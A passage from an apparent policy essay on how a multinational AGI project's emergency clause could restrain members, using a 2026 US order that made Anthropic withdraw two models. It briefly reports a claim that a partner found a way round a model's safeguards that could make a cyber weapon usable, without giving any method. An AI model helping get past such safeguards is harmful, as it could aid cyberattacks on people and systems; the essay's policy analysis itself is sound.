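Supporters of a broad clause can argue that founders who cannot foresee the crisis cannot list the powers it will require, and that a narrow power may miss its target, as Sonic Labs' freeze did. Facing disaster, whoever holds the power might then ignore the whole clause, including the limits that would have been most useful. And if the alternative is a hostile state with a permanent lead, some founders may prefer the risk of capture by an ally.

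The last point matters because it changes the break-even calculation. If capture by the US would do half as much harm as a rival's victory, the founders should accept twice as much risk of it. But they would be judging whoever governed the US during the crisis, possibly decades after they signed. A broad clause would also let the holder remove the limits on its own power, which no plausible emergency requires. The founders could keep the exclusions fixed and still add new defensive powers during the crisis by a vote of six.

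### Whether members would use national powers instead

A fast-track clause restrains a member only if the member uses it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the US and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

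The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

The Commerce Department probably relied on export control law. Rozenshtein considers this plausible but notes that such controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises further doubts about whether giving people potential access to a model counts as an export. When Just Security analysed the order, the government had not published the text or its reasons.

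Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. They had lasted 18 days. Under the draft clause, extending them beyond the first 14 days would have required the votes of six founders. Instead, the U.S. government alone judged the danger, chose the remedy and decided when to end it.

In a joint AGI project, a similar order could keep British or Japanese engineers out of the American data centres and cut the other eight founders off from models they had paid for. It would not suspend anybody's veto, because it would not be a project decision. It would also take effect within hours, and nine governments would find it hard to vote that quickly.

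Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order to set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government turned to a compulsory power almost as soon as it had announced a voluntary process, though the vetting system may not have been ready and Fable was already public. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration later completed a "voluntary framework" without publishing it, and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

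One order against a private company is weak evidence about how the US would treat treaty partners. A government might hesitate to lock out allies who had helped pay for the data centres, and this order only withdrew models, which is usually safer than deploying them. The government also restored access. But the allies noticed how little control they had. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports alarm in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, all of which would be founders of Intelsat for AGI. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that a German member of the European Parliament called for the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain.

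Other founders have national powers. The Netherlands could stop exporting the machines that make advanced chips, and Japan or Germany could withhold other parts of the supply chain. If each member used these powers whenever it disliked the result of a vote, the project's own rules would have little effect.

The treaty could treat any national order that interferes with the project as an emergency measure, so that the order would lapse after 14 days unless six founders approved it. The members would need to write this rule into their own laws, since a US official might otherwise follow an American statute and break the treaty. Even then, Congress could later repeal the US law, and a president might claim a constitutional power to ignore it.

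The US would therefore need a practical reason to use the fast-track clause rather than a national order. A national order could give it control of the data centres on its own territory, but the clause could also give it the half of the project's computing outside the US, its allies' intelligence and continued supplies of chip-making equipment. If AI progress made the American half of the computing sufficient, the US would depend less on its allies and have much less reason to accept the clause's limits.
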